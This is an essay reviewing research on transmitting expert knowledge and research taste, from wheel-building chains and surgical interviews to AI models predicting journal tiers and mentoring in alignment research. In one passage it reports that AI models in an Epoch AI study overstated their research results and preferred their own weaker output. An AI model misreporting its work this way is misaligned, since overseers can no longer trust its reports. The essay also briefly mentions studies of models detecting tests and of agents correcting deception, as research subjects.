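Each person had five attempts and passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five. The average time fell from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the best possible time was about 23. But on a ten-question test of which wheels would roll faster, the last people in the chains scored no better than the first.

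In other chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both the moment of inertia and the balance, and 18 were irrelevant. People who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of settings and understood the other factor less well. So written explanations can hold learners back if the writer has understood only part of the problem.

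In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon objected that every question on the test offered "no difference" as an answer, and it was always wrong. When they repeated the experiment with new tests without that option, understanding rose along with speed.

The objection explains the low scores in Lille better than it explains the lack of improvement. If people chose "no difference" a third of the time whatever they knew, any measured gain in understanding would have been a third smaller but still present. The new result is a more serious challenge, though it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people may have understood more after seeing faster wheels.

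Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again came close to the maximum speed. Newcomers often did slightly worse on their first attempt than the person before them, apparently because they tried their own ideas first. Högberg and colleagues argue that the task can't settle the dispute because it records only what people do and doesn't reveal how they think.

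In all three versions, a few numbers from a stranger helped people build a better wheel. The numbers helped because people could test the wheel and get a precise result within half a minute, which is rarely possible in engineering or research projects. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that copying without understanding works only while conditions stay the same, a limit that also applied to the aircraft safety factor.

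### What surgeons leave out

Even people who understand their work well may explain it badly. *Cognitive task analysis* is a structured way of interviewing experts, meant to recover what they would otherwise leave out. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training* lists among its methods watching experts work, asking them to think aloud, prompting their memory with questions and going over critical incidents. In surgery, an interviewer goes through an operation step by step and asks about the decisions, common errors and skills involved in each step.

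In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. They filmed three surgeons teaching it and compared what they said with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with six surgeons. On average, the three left out 71% of the points of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, surgeons described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

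Three surgeons are too few to give a reliable average, and a step may be missing because a surgeon doesn't consider it necessary. But the rise from 44% to 66% shows that the surgeons could put much of the missing knowledge into words once somebody asked, which makes that part relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms. The interviews still missed a third of the steps, which is a good reason to question several experts. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026), from two surgical societies, typically calls for more than 15 experts, with the work expected to take three to six months.

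The results can improve training. According to *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, surgeons who trained this way for hip replacements worked faster, made fewer errors and positioned the artificial socket more accurately. But the article also says that a mentor must be present, so this training improves a mentor's teaching but doesn't replace the mentor.

### Sitting near the team

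In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied how software engineers at a large online retailer corrected each other's work from 2019 to 2024. Colleagues had to review each engineer's code before it went live, and they wrote comments on it. Some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because a new colleague couldn't find a desk near the rest.

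Before the pandemic, engineers who sat with their whole team received 1.92 more comments on each program than engineers on the divided teams. Once everyone worked from home, they received only 0.57 more. The difference, 1.35 comments, estimates the effect of sitting together. Adjusting for each engineer's usual level of feedback raises the estimate to 1.47 comments, or 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team didn't change in the same way, so the teams probably weren't just doing different kinds of work.

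A program trained on other engineers' ratings classified most of the lost comments as useful. Yet all this feedback was in writing, and reviewers could have sent just as much from home. Sitting together seems to have made people more willing to ask for it. Engineers who sat near their teammates asked 48% more follow-up questions. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states away. The knowledge could be passed on in writing, but the learner had to ask for it and a colleague had to read the learner's work closely enough to respond.

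Sitting together helped junior engineers most but reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main website code, a large difference given that engineers typically wrote about two.

The firm later required three office days a week. Engineers whose teams were all in one city then introduced serious bugs less often than engineers on scattered teams. The difference was 1.4 percentage points overall and 2.7 points among newcomers, and the overall rate of serious bugs was 3.5%. This comparison is less reliable than the one between buildings because people on scattered teams tended to be older and to have been at the firm longer, although Emanuel and colleagues adjusted for both.

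### A model that read 320 tutoring exchanges

Interviews depend on what experts can put into words, and mentoring takes up their time. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by having an AI model write down experts' methods after reading examples of their work.

The examples came from real maths lessons with young children. In one, a child says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. An expert teacher, asked later for a better reply, suggests drawing 4 cookies and erasing 3.

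OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) generated an eight-step guide from 320 such exchanges, each with both replies. The steps are to find the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with encouragement. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with the experts' own account, which other researchers had produced through cognitive task analysis with four tutors. That account has three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy from a list and identify the strategy's purpose.

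Cho and colleagues then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and divided them into groups of 85 to 99. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies before replying to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and averaged the two scores.

| Guide given to the novices | Average shortfall from the experts' score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
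| GPT-4o's guide, written without reading any exchanges | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 (slightly above the experts) |

Novices with the eight-step guide came 0.517 points closer to the experts than novices with the experts' own account. Most of this gain was in the caring score, which improved by 0.818. Together, these figures imply a gain in usefulness of only about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. About 60% of the replies from the eight-step group opened with something like "Good try". Opening with encouragement was an instruction in the guide, but only one option in a long list in the experts' account.

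The scoring is another weakness, because the same model wrote the guide and marked the replies, though a different company's model gave similar results. Cho and colleagues also had eight experienced tutors rate 40 replies. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the model's scores were less reliable on the quality that matters more for learning maths. No child saw the replies, so the study can't show whether anyone would have learned more from them.

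The last row of the table is also a reason for doubt, because taken literally it means beginners became as good as experienced teachers after a few minutes of reading. More likely, the scores leave out much of what the teachers know, such as what to do when the child's next answer is wrong too.

When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the eight-step guide made them 0.40 and 0.60 points more useful than two sets of general teaching tips did. The exchanges therefore seem to have contained something specific to teaching maths. The format also mattered, since the guide lost its advantage over the experts' account when the model had to fit it into three steps. An interviewer who turned the experts' list of options into direct instructions might have narrowed this gap without AI.

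Cho and colleagues see their result as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but it supports only the weak version, because the eight steps are ordinary sentences that any of the four tutors could have said. Perhaps the tutors thought that encouraging a child was too obvious to mention. The method is still promising for trades that keep records of expert work, because it produces advice that experts can read and correct, unlike a model that only predicts which papers journals will publish.

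### Minutes and years

These studies suggest that written instructions work best when the reader can follow them at once or can quickly see whether they have worked. "Begin by acknowledging the effort" meets the first condition, and a wheel setting meets both. Examples help if the learner already knows which features matter. The flint students didn't, and needed someone to point them out. Correction is most useful when learners can't see their own mistakes, as with a new engineer whose code runs but will confuse the next person who changes it.

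Short experiments probably make text look better than it would over a career. Suppose a guide raises a beginner's score from 40 to 60 at once but adds nothing later, while a mentor raises it by 10 points a year. On the first afternoon the guide's reader is 20 points ahead, but after three years the mentor's student is ahead by 10. Short experiments could instead make text look worse than it would over a career, if practice eventually teaches everyone the same things. Morgan and colleagues accept that their groups might have converged with enough time, though they expect the differences to grow first, since skilled knapping takes years to learn.

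The only evidence here on lasting effects comes from the software engineers. Those who had sat with their teams before the offices closed still introduced fewer bugs, by about 3 percentage points, while everyone worked from home, even though all the teams were then getting similar amounts of feedback. They seem to have kept what they learned, but the evidence covers only months. It also concerns bugs, which are easier to recognise than a poor choice of what to build.

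## Can AI models learn research taste from past judgments?

GPT-4o wrote its tutoring guide by reading examples of expert work. In the 1970s and 1980s, builders of AI systems had instead interviewed experts and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which made up an *expert system*. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, used about 600 rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind test in 1979, specialists rated its prescriptions for ten meningitis cases at least as highly as those of Stanford's faculty.

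But building such systems was slow. Experts left out steps, gave rules with unstated exceptions and disagreed with one another, and any new rule could clash with the old ones. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work, said the field's bottleneck was getting knowledge out of experts. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought interviewing experts was bound to disappoint, because experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use.

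Programs can learn rules from examples instead of from interviews with experts. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two methods on soybean diseases. A computer named the right disease about 72% of the time using rules supplied by a plant pathologist, and about 97% of the time using rules that a program had worked out from about 300 diagnosed plants.

Current AI models learn from examples instead of explicit rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model until its answers match those in the examples. Researchers are now trying this on *research taste*, the ability to judge which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing before the outcome is known. Unlike a plant disease, which has a correct diagnosis, a research idea may take years to show its value, so the examples have to come from the opinions of editors, reviewers and readers.

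### Guessing the journal from the idea

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journals' publication decisions as their examples. They sorted journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. An AI model then reduced each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch describes a study of whether listing video gaming on a CV affects a job applicant's chances. The model being tested has to predict the journal's tier from the pitch, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

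In management, the best model, a small one trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers, was right 59.2% of the time. Gong and colleagues also showed the 120 test pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority verdict was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading general-purpose models from early 2026, given a description of each tier but no examples, averaged 31.1%.

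The comparison with the editors was slightly uneven. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and Gong and colleagues dropped the 31 pitches on which the experts tied. Junior researchers rated the same pitches, and the accuracy of their majority verdict rose from 36.1% with about three votes per pitch to 40.8% with about 21. A larger panel of editors might also have gained a few points, though probably not enough to match the model.

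The trained model also had thousands of examples from which it could learn where one tier ends and the next begins, while the editors had to guess. The editors agreed somewhat on which pitches were better, but hardly at all on which tier each belonged to. The general-purpose models had similar trouble assigning tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom one.

The gap narrows in a test that doesn't depend on those boundaries. Given two pitches, a trained version of GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher tier 84.3% of the time, against 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before training. Chance is 50%, so GPT-4.1 had 26 points above chance before training and 34 after. Much of the gain from training in the four-tier test therefore probably came from learning where the boundaries lay.

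The trained models were right more often when they were more confident. Across the eight fields, they were right about 95% of the time on the 10% of pitches where they were most confident. The editors' confidence had no detectable relation to whether they were right. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest letting models handle the clear cases and sending the rest to human reviewers.

### Quality or fashion?

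Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a measure of merit. It may also reflect things that have little to do with evaluation, such as a paper's type and topic. Their models did best in psychology, at 85.5%, where the top tier includes *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, which mostly publish reviews of existing research. The second tier includes a journal of environmental psychology, and the bottom tier includes journals on religion, on reproduction and infancy, and on the Pacific Rim. A model could score well there by recognising these differences, even if it could not tell which ideas are good.

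Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have used such surface cues too, yet those models scored close to chance. But a model would learn only from training that this list puts environmental psychology in the second tier and the psychology of religion in the fourth.

The management models also did poorly in the other seven fields, where the best of them averaged only 37.9%. A general sense of what makes a good research question should have carried over better, although each field also has its own standards. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to just the question, the large model's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but one small model's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. That small model had therefore relied heavily on details in the longer text.

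Another management model was trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 and scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It rated too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues think journals had raised their standards as competition grew. A change in fashion could also explain the result, if topics fresh in 2018 had become routine by 2025. Comparing papers on the same topic would help separate quality from fashion, and so would checking whether the ideas in top journals led to results that others could repeat.

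### How much of a preference fits into written criteria?

If a model can learn a field's preferences from examples, researchers can also ask how much of what it learned somebody could have written down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts that people had voted on, accepted or given prizes to, in seven fields from mathematics to jokes. They then tried to predict those choices in three ways:

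- **Programs** check things a computer can settle, such as whether new code passes its tests.
- **Written criteria** are descriptions such as "every inference warranted, no jumps". A language model scores each text against them, and a second model combines these scores with the programs' results.
- **The full model** trains directly on the texts and on what people chose, usually with the other scores as extra information.

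Spangher and colleagues score each method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. This number is called the AUC, and guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria recover is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}-0.5}.$$

| Choice to predict | Programs | Programs and written criteria | Full model | Share recovered by criteria |
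|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which maths answer the questioner accepted | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Which press releases the news media picked up | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| Which jokes readers voted for | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which research papers gathered citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Which short stories readers voted for | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Written criteria recovered on average about 61% of the predictable preference in academic peer review and in creative writing. They recovered 85% in humour, 86% in programming and in public comments on proposed regulations, 88% in mathematics and 89% in press releases.

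The study's introduction is inconsistent about humour. It groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where criteria do worst, and then calls it highly articulable. The detailed results support the second description. Across the five humour tasks with a full model, criteria recover between 68% and 96%, with a median of 85%. Programs do badly on humour, recovering a median of 30%.

However, "articulable" here means only that a language model can apply the criteria, which is a weaker requirement than helping a person do the work. For example, one of the strongest criteria for jokes was how likely they were to be shared. A language model can score a joke on that, but the score doesn't explain the joke, and a comedian can't use the criterion as an instruction.

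Two people compared texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria, and found that these texts were often clear, surprising or new. Naming these qualities doesn't tell a judge how to detect them. Novelty also depends on what else people have written. The full model has trained on thousands of other texts from the same source, while a judge with one text and one criterion has much less to compare it with.

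### Larger crowds, larger gaps

Written criteria recovered the largest share where a few experts had picked winners and the smallest where crowds had voted. For research papers, they recovered 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the full model and the criteria tended to grow with the number of people judging (a rank correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues find this consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

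But nobody assigned the number of judges at random. Crowds mostly vote on stories, jokes and online answers, while small panels award prizes, so the tasks differ in many other ways. People may also favor things because they are already popular, as when they cite a paper because others have.

Spangher and colleagues refuse to call the gap tacit knowledge. They tried adding criteria, rewording them and using stronger models as judges. None of this closed the gap, but that rules out only some of the other explanations. No expert wrote criteria specifically for the study, so a good editor might still put some of the missing preference into words.

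Part of the gap may also have nothing to do with preference, because the full model can pick up clues such as a text's length or topic. When Spangher and colleagues statistically removed everything associated with a long list of such clues, the full model still beat the written criteria in only three of 13 tasks: votes for stories, citations of papers, and a third where the difference was within the noise. This test is deliberately harsh, since it removes the effect of length even though a longer story may really be better. Still, the case for a large unwritten component now rests mainly on those first two tasks. For citations, the models read only abstracts and background data, so they may have learned more about which subjects attract attention than about which papers are good.

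### Conversations that never reach print

Harry Collins thinks no amount of published text can fully teach a language model how scientists decide what to take seriously. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that scientists decide this largely by talking in closed groups of experts, before much of the work is published. Models that learn from writing should therefore be least reliable where a science is newest.

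Their example comes from a 2014 study by Collins. He sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard type of detector could not find the waves. One of them called it "professionally done", but they recognised it as fringe science and didn't pursue it. Collins listed eight reasons for their judgment, drawing on their answers and his own knowledge of the field. For example, the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little. The journal's authors tended to cite one another, and the paper's style and hostility to relativity were typical of cranks.

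Most of this list could go into a manual. A newcomer could look up the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne object that nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, but a model trained on examples can learn a threshold that nobody has stated. Style is harder to describe, but a model can read it in the text. The physicists also judged the paper more by where it came from than by whether its argument was sound. This is a sensible way to save time, but they would also have dismissed an outsider who was right.

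Gong's models were not given the author or journal and took part in no conversations, yet they learned a good deal about what journals choose. Collins and Thorne could answer that human conversations had shaped the record the models learned from. That is surely true, but it also means that much of what people settled in conversation survives in print. Their argument is stronger on timing, because any model that learns from publications will pick up a change in judgment only after people have made it. The model trained on older management articles lost 12 points.

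### Proofs that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne also use the written record to explain why models improve. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but later models passed. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to new human writing about the puzzle or corrections by the developers, rather than to better reasoning.

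This explanation can't account for a proof that nobody had written. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

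Models can therefore go well beyond what people have written, at least where the answer can be checked. A proof checker gives prompt, clear feedback that doesn't depend on a community of experts. Collins and Thorne accept that machines could do well in sciences where everyone agrees on the rules and the work is solving set puzzles. Moshkovitz's description suggests more originality than puzzle-solving. But mathematicians had already decided that these conjectures mattered, so the proofs are little evidence that a model can choose a good problem for itself.

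Chuma and colleagues argue that a proof checker examines only the finished proof, while the judgment that guided the model's search stays in its learned weights, where nobody can read it. They have a stake in this complaint because they are promoting a computer memory that keeps a readable record. If they are right, a model can acquire something like a mathematician's unspoken sense of what to try next by practising against a checker instead of working beside a mathematician.

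They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions now often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than other solutions normally do. The person who prompted the model may be unable to answer questions about the result. Part of a good problem's value is what people learn from solving it, which a proof checker doesn't measure.

### Research without a set problem

Models have done worse when they had to decide what to try. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. The models could measure whether each method worked, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain their poor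 performance. But each trial was expensive, which meant they had to choose well what to test.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions is a small sample, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach.

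Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that does this can't reliably improve its research by grading itself.

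Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar bias on a much larger scale. They had AI models propose hypotheses about puzzles in scientists' own papers, and 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses. AI judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings and strongly favoured AI-generated ones when judging novelty. A small model trained on the scientists' preferences beat leading models by up to 27% and exceeded the level of agreement between the scientists.

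### What does agreement with experts establish?

A model can agree with experts better than they agree with one another without being a better judge than they are. Cortes and Lawrence separated the opinion that reviewers share from each reviewer's personal opinion. If these have variances $s$ and $p$, two reviewers' ratings correlate at

$$r=\frac{s}{s+p},$$

while a model that has learned only the shared opinion correlates with each reviewer at $\sqrt{r}$, which is higher. Cortes and Lawrence's estimates give about 0.50 between two reviewers and 0.71 between the model and a reviewer. The model does better because it has no personal opinions to add. If the shared opinion is mistaken, the model will repeat the mistake more consistently than any one reviewer.

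The scientists in Bao's study shared a preference for familiar, probable hypotheses over novel ones. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however good they thought it was. A model that learns from these scientists' choices may learn their caution and the senior scientists' reluctance along with their scientific judgment.

Some tests of research taste require little judgment. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, ask models to score 300 papers and compare the scores with an index. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. They chose these weights by looking at what predicts citations and journal standing in quantum physics, then applied them to fields as different as medicine and finance. Models generally did better when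 they could use tools that look up publication data, as expected when the index is built from the same kind of data.

If a model can predict a field's verdicts on new work, those verdicts must follow a pattern that is at least partly visible in the text. This counts against any claim that only people who have worked together can learn the pattern. We can't tell from this whether the pattern is good judgment or shared prejudice, because a model can learn either from examples.

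It also doesn't mean that anyone has put the judgment into words. When Gong and colleagues trained models to reason in words before answering, the result was 40.3%, well below the 59.2% of the best model that gave only a verdict. A student could still practise with such a model by ranking ideas and then comparing answers, which would give much faster feedback than waiting for journals. But the student would be learning what journals accept, including what happens to be in fashion.

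Researchers need to test a model's taste against outcomes that the experts' verdicts didn't produce. Before 2019, a model trained on American building approvals would have learned to pass very thick concrete slabs without stirrups. It would have predicted officials' decisions accurately, and training on more approvals would only have made it more confident. Engineers exposed the error by loading deep slabs and beams until they broke.

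## Can alignment research taste be written down?

Alignment researchers rarely have a test as decisive as loading a slab until it breaks. Many of them worry most about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to judge which experiments on today's models will still matter for those systems. They call this judgment research taste. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, lists 30 posts on the subject, the oldest from 2021.

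Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, gave one of the fuller accounts of research taste in 2025. He uses "taste" to mean the judgment behind any research decision without an obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue and which finding to put first in the paper. It includes intuition, the quick feeling that a result is important or that an idea is a dead end, and enough technical understanding to work out why an experiment would fail. It also includes a picture of the whole field and enough conviction to keep going when early results are bad.

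Nanda thinks people can learn the technical understanding and the picture of the field largely by reading and talking to experts. To develop intuition, they need examples, which come slowly. A researcher who finishes an experiment every two working days sees over a hundred results a year, while one who picks a new project every six months sees how two choices turned out, and may not learn why. So Nanda expects people to get good at designing experiments long before they get good at choosing projects. He also warns that people usually feel conviction well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

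A mentor can supply answers sooner. Nanda advises students to predict what the mentor will say before asking, then work out the reason for any difference and restate it to the mentor in their own words. This trains a student to predict the mentor, which helps only if the mentor is right.

### Four written guides

In 2024 Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published tips for experimental work. One is to test an idea in the quickest way possible, for instance by prompting an existing model before training a new one. A beginner can follow this advice the same day. But the tips help most if the reader already has an idea worth trying, and beginners often get theirs from a mentor. In January 2025 Perez and three colleagues added more practical advice in a guide to research slides.

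In 2021, Paul Christiano described a method for theoretical work. The researcher proposes a way of training a safe AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous one. If the story holds up, the researcher changes the proposal and starts again. Anyone can follow these steps, but telling a plausible story from a silly one takes some knowledge. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment theorist, has more recently urged newcomers to use this method five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and mainly on complete proposals. A proposal for a single component can look sound because the difficulty has moved to another component that nobody is examining.

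Chris Olah, who did much of the early work on how neural networks work internally, wrote exercises for developing research taste. In one, a student lists research ideas, asks a mentor to rate each one, and discusses the ratings that seem surprising. The instructions fit in a few lines, but the exercise needs a mentor. Nanda's later advice to predict the mentor's answer is similar.

Thomas Kwa's research journal, published with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in 2023, records research instead of giving instructions. A reader can stop before a decision, guess what comes next and check the guess against the journal. The reader needs enough background to follow the experiments, and the journal can't show whether a different choice would have worked better.

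Nobody seems to have compared people who used any of these guides with people who didn't. As written, the guides cover how to run and criticise a project better than how to choose one.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. Its main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows who do well can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, fellows use the early weeks to refine or rethink a project and work out what good progress looks like in open-ended research.

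Applicants first go through a central screening, which for experimental work can include tests of coding and research taste. They then apply to particular mentors, who interview some of them and rank the ones they want. Applicants rank the mentors too, and a matching process uses both lists.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, describes selection for the summer 2026 group of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, in the middle of the 4 to 7% range that MATS gives. Of the 108 who accepted, 40 went to their first choice of mentor or team and 66 to one of their top three.

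The taste test asks applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by an applicant to the autumn round, describes a test of about an hour and a half that was hard to prepare for. In the summer round, mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the top tier of the test and 12% of those in the bottom tier. Mentors seem to have known the results, though, so the gap may show only that they used the scores, not that the test measures taste. The test's markers also flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools. These applicants averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top tier, so a chatbot could apparently supply whatever the test measures.

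It would be better to check whether the test predicts how fellows perform, but the summer fellows had only just started when the analysis appeared. In earlier groups, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. All the application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive groups. These figures suggest that nobody can reliably rank the good applicants in advance, but they cover only people who were admitted, so the applications may still have identified unsuitable people.

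### What happens to the fellows

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This shows that its fellows tend to stay in the field, but not how many would have been there anyway. The same problem arises with Nobel laureates' students. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty and looks for people already committed to the subject. Asked what they might have done otherwise, half of its 2023 fellows said independent research and 46% said studying on their own. They could choose more than one answer, but many clearly had no plans to leave the field.

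In the same survey, 61% of fellows said that at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. A 2025 survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Better research or technical skill was the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference had a combined 75. These figures include only people who chose to reply. Even so, much of what alumni valued would have helped their careers without improving their judgment.

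Mentors' ratings can't easily separate the two either. Mentors score fellows on subject skill, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and a single common factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in those scores. Fellows who are strong in one area may also be strong in the others, or mentors may give fellows they like higher scores on everything.

MATS could get much better evidence from its waiting list, which had about 63 people on it in summer 2026. It could draw lots for the last places among applicants whom mentors rated about equally, follow the winners and losers for a few years, and have judges compare their research without knowing who had been a fellow.

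### Months saved, or assumptions inherited

Supporters of mentoring say it saves newcomers years of mistakes. Africa (2026), in *Taste = saying things that are obvious*, gives two examples from working with Geoffrey Irving, a senior alignment researcher. In one project, Irving suggested replaying records of models' real use, which takes few resources, to study whether models detect when they are being tested. Africa and a colleague tried another method first, and found after a few months that replaying worked very well. In the other project, they skipped the systematic search Irving had recommended and got good results that were hard to explain.

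Irving says his suggestions are just things that seem obvious to him. Each fits in a sentence, so the advice itself could be written down. But Irving didn't know which of his obvious thoughts his colleagues lacked, so this is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's scheme. The examples show that a good adviser can save months, though Africa chose them because the advice was right and doesn't say how often it was wrong.

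John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, thinks the field has been selecting for the wrong work. Researchers who choose tractable problems get results, and results bring jobs, funding and students. Those who choose harder problems may have nothing to show after a year, so they leave or switch. Suppose a field starts evenly divided between the two groups, and in each generation 60% of the people on tractable problems stay but only 20% of the others do. After two generations, 90% of those who remain work on tractable problems, and so do most of the available mentors, even if nobody decided that those problems mattered more.

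Benson-Tilsen adds that the most important problems tend to be hard to explain, which makes it hard to find funding, collaborators or a mentor for them. A newcomer who learns from available mentors also picks up their background assumptions and may not question them for years. He has suggested paying some newcomers to investigate the subject from scratch for one to four years. He concedes that this would be expensive and that he doesn't know how to spot the people who would succeed.

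Employers' hiring preferences give Wentworth some support. In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS found that employers strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on established research programmes. They also relied heavily on references from researchers they knew, because few organisations had enough senior staff to train people. Such references give employers information about how someone works, but they also let established researchers choose people who share their views. Most of the organisations doing technical work, however, expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

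Selecting people for visible results also removes those with bad ideas. From outside, someone stuck on a deep problem looks much like someone who is confused. Benson-Tilsen answers that arguments can rule out whole classes of solution without an experiment. One critic expects the most useful research to come from people who try something very simple, get a surprising result and follow it up. They disagree partly because Benson-Tilsen doesn't think today's language models are minds in the sense that matters, so he expects to learn little about future systems from studying them.

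Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about automating alignment research in 2025, argues that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to judge because often the only way to evaluate it is to think about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith would automate the experimental research first and use it to improve ways of checking conceptual research.

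His optimism about the experimental part has since gained some support. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described AI agents that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. On the benchmark for deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. When ideas can be tested quickly on a benchmark, an agent can try many of them and needs less taste to choose between them. This doesn't answer Wentworth, who thinks problems that can be tested this way get too much attention. Anthropic also notes that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

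### Do alignment researchers share a taste?

If taste is a skill that experienced researchers share, they should often prefer the same proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their scores and revise them. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

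Discussion alone didn't help, as overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only for judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence after talking. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart out of five, and estimated that other researchers would agree on the better proposal in 77% of them. Claude Fable 5, the best AI model tested, agreed in 60%. So researchers share some taste, but mainly in the clear cases.

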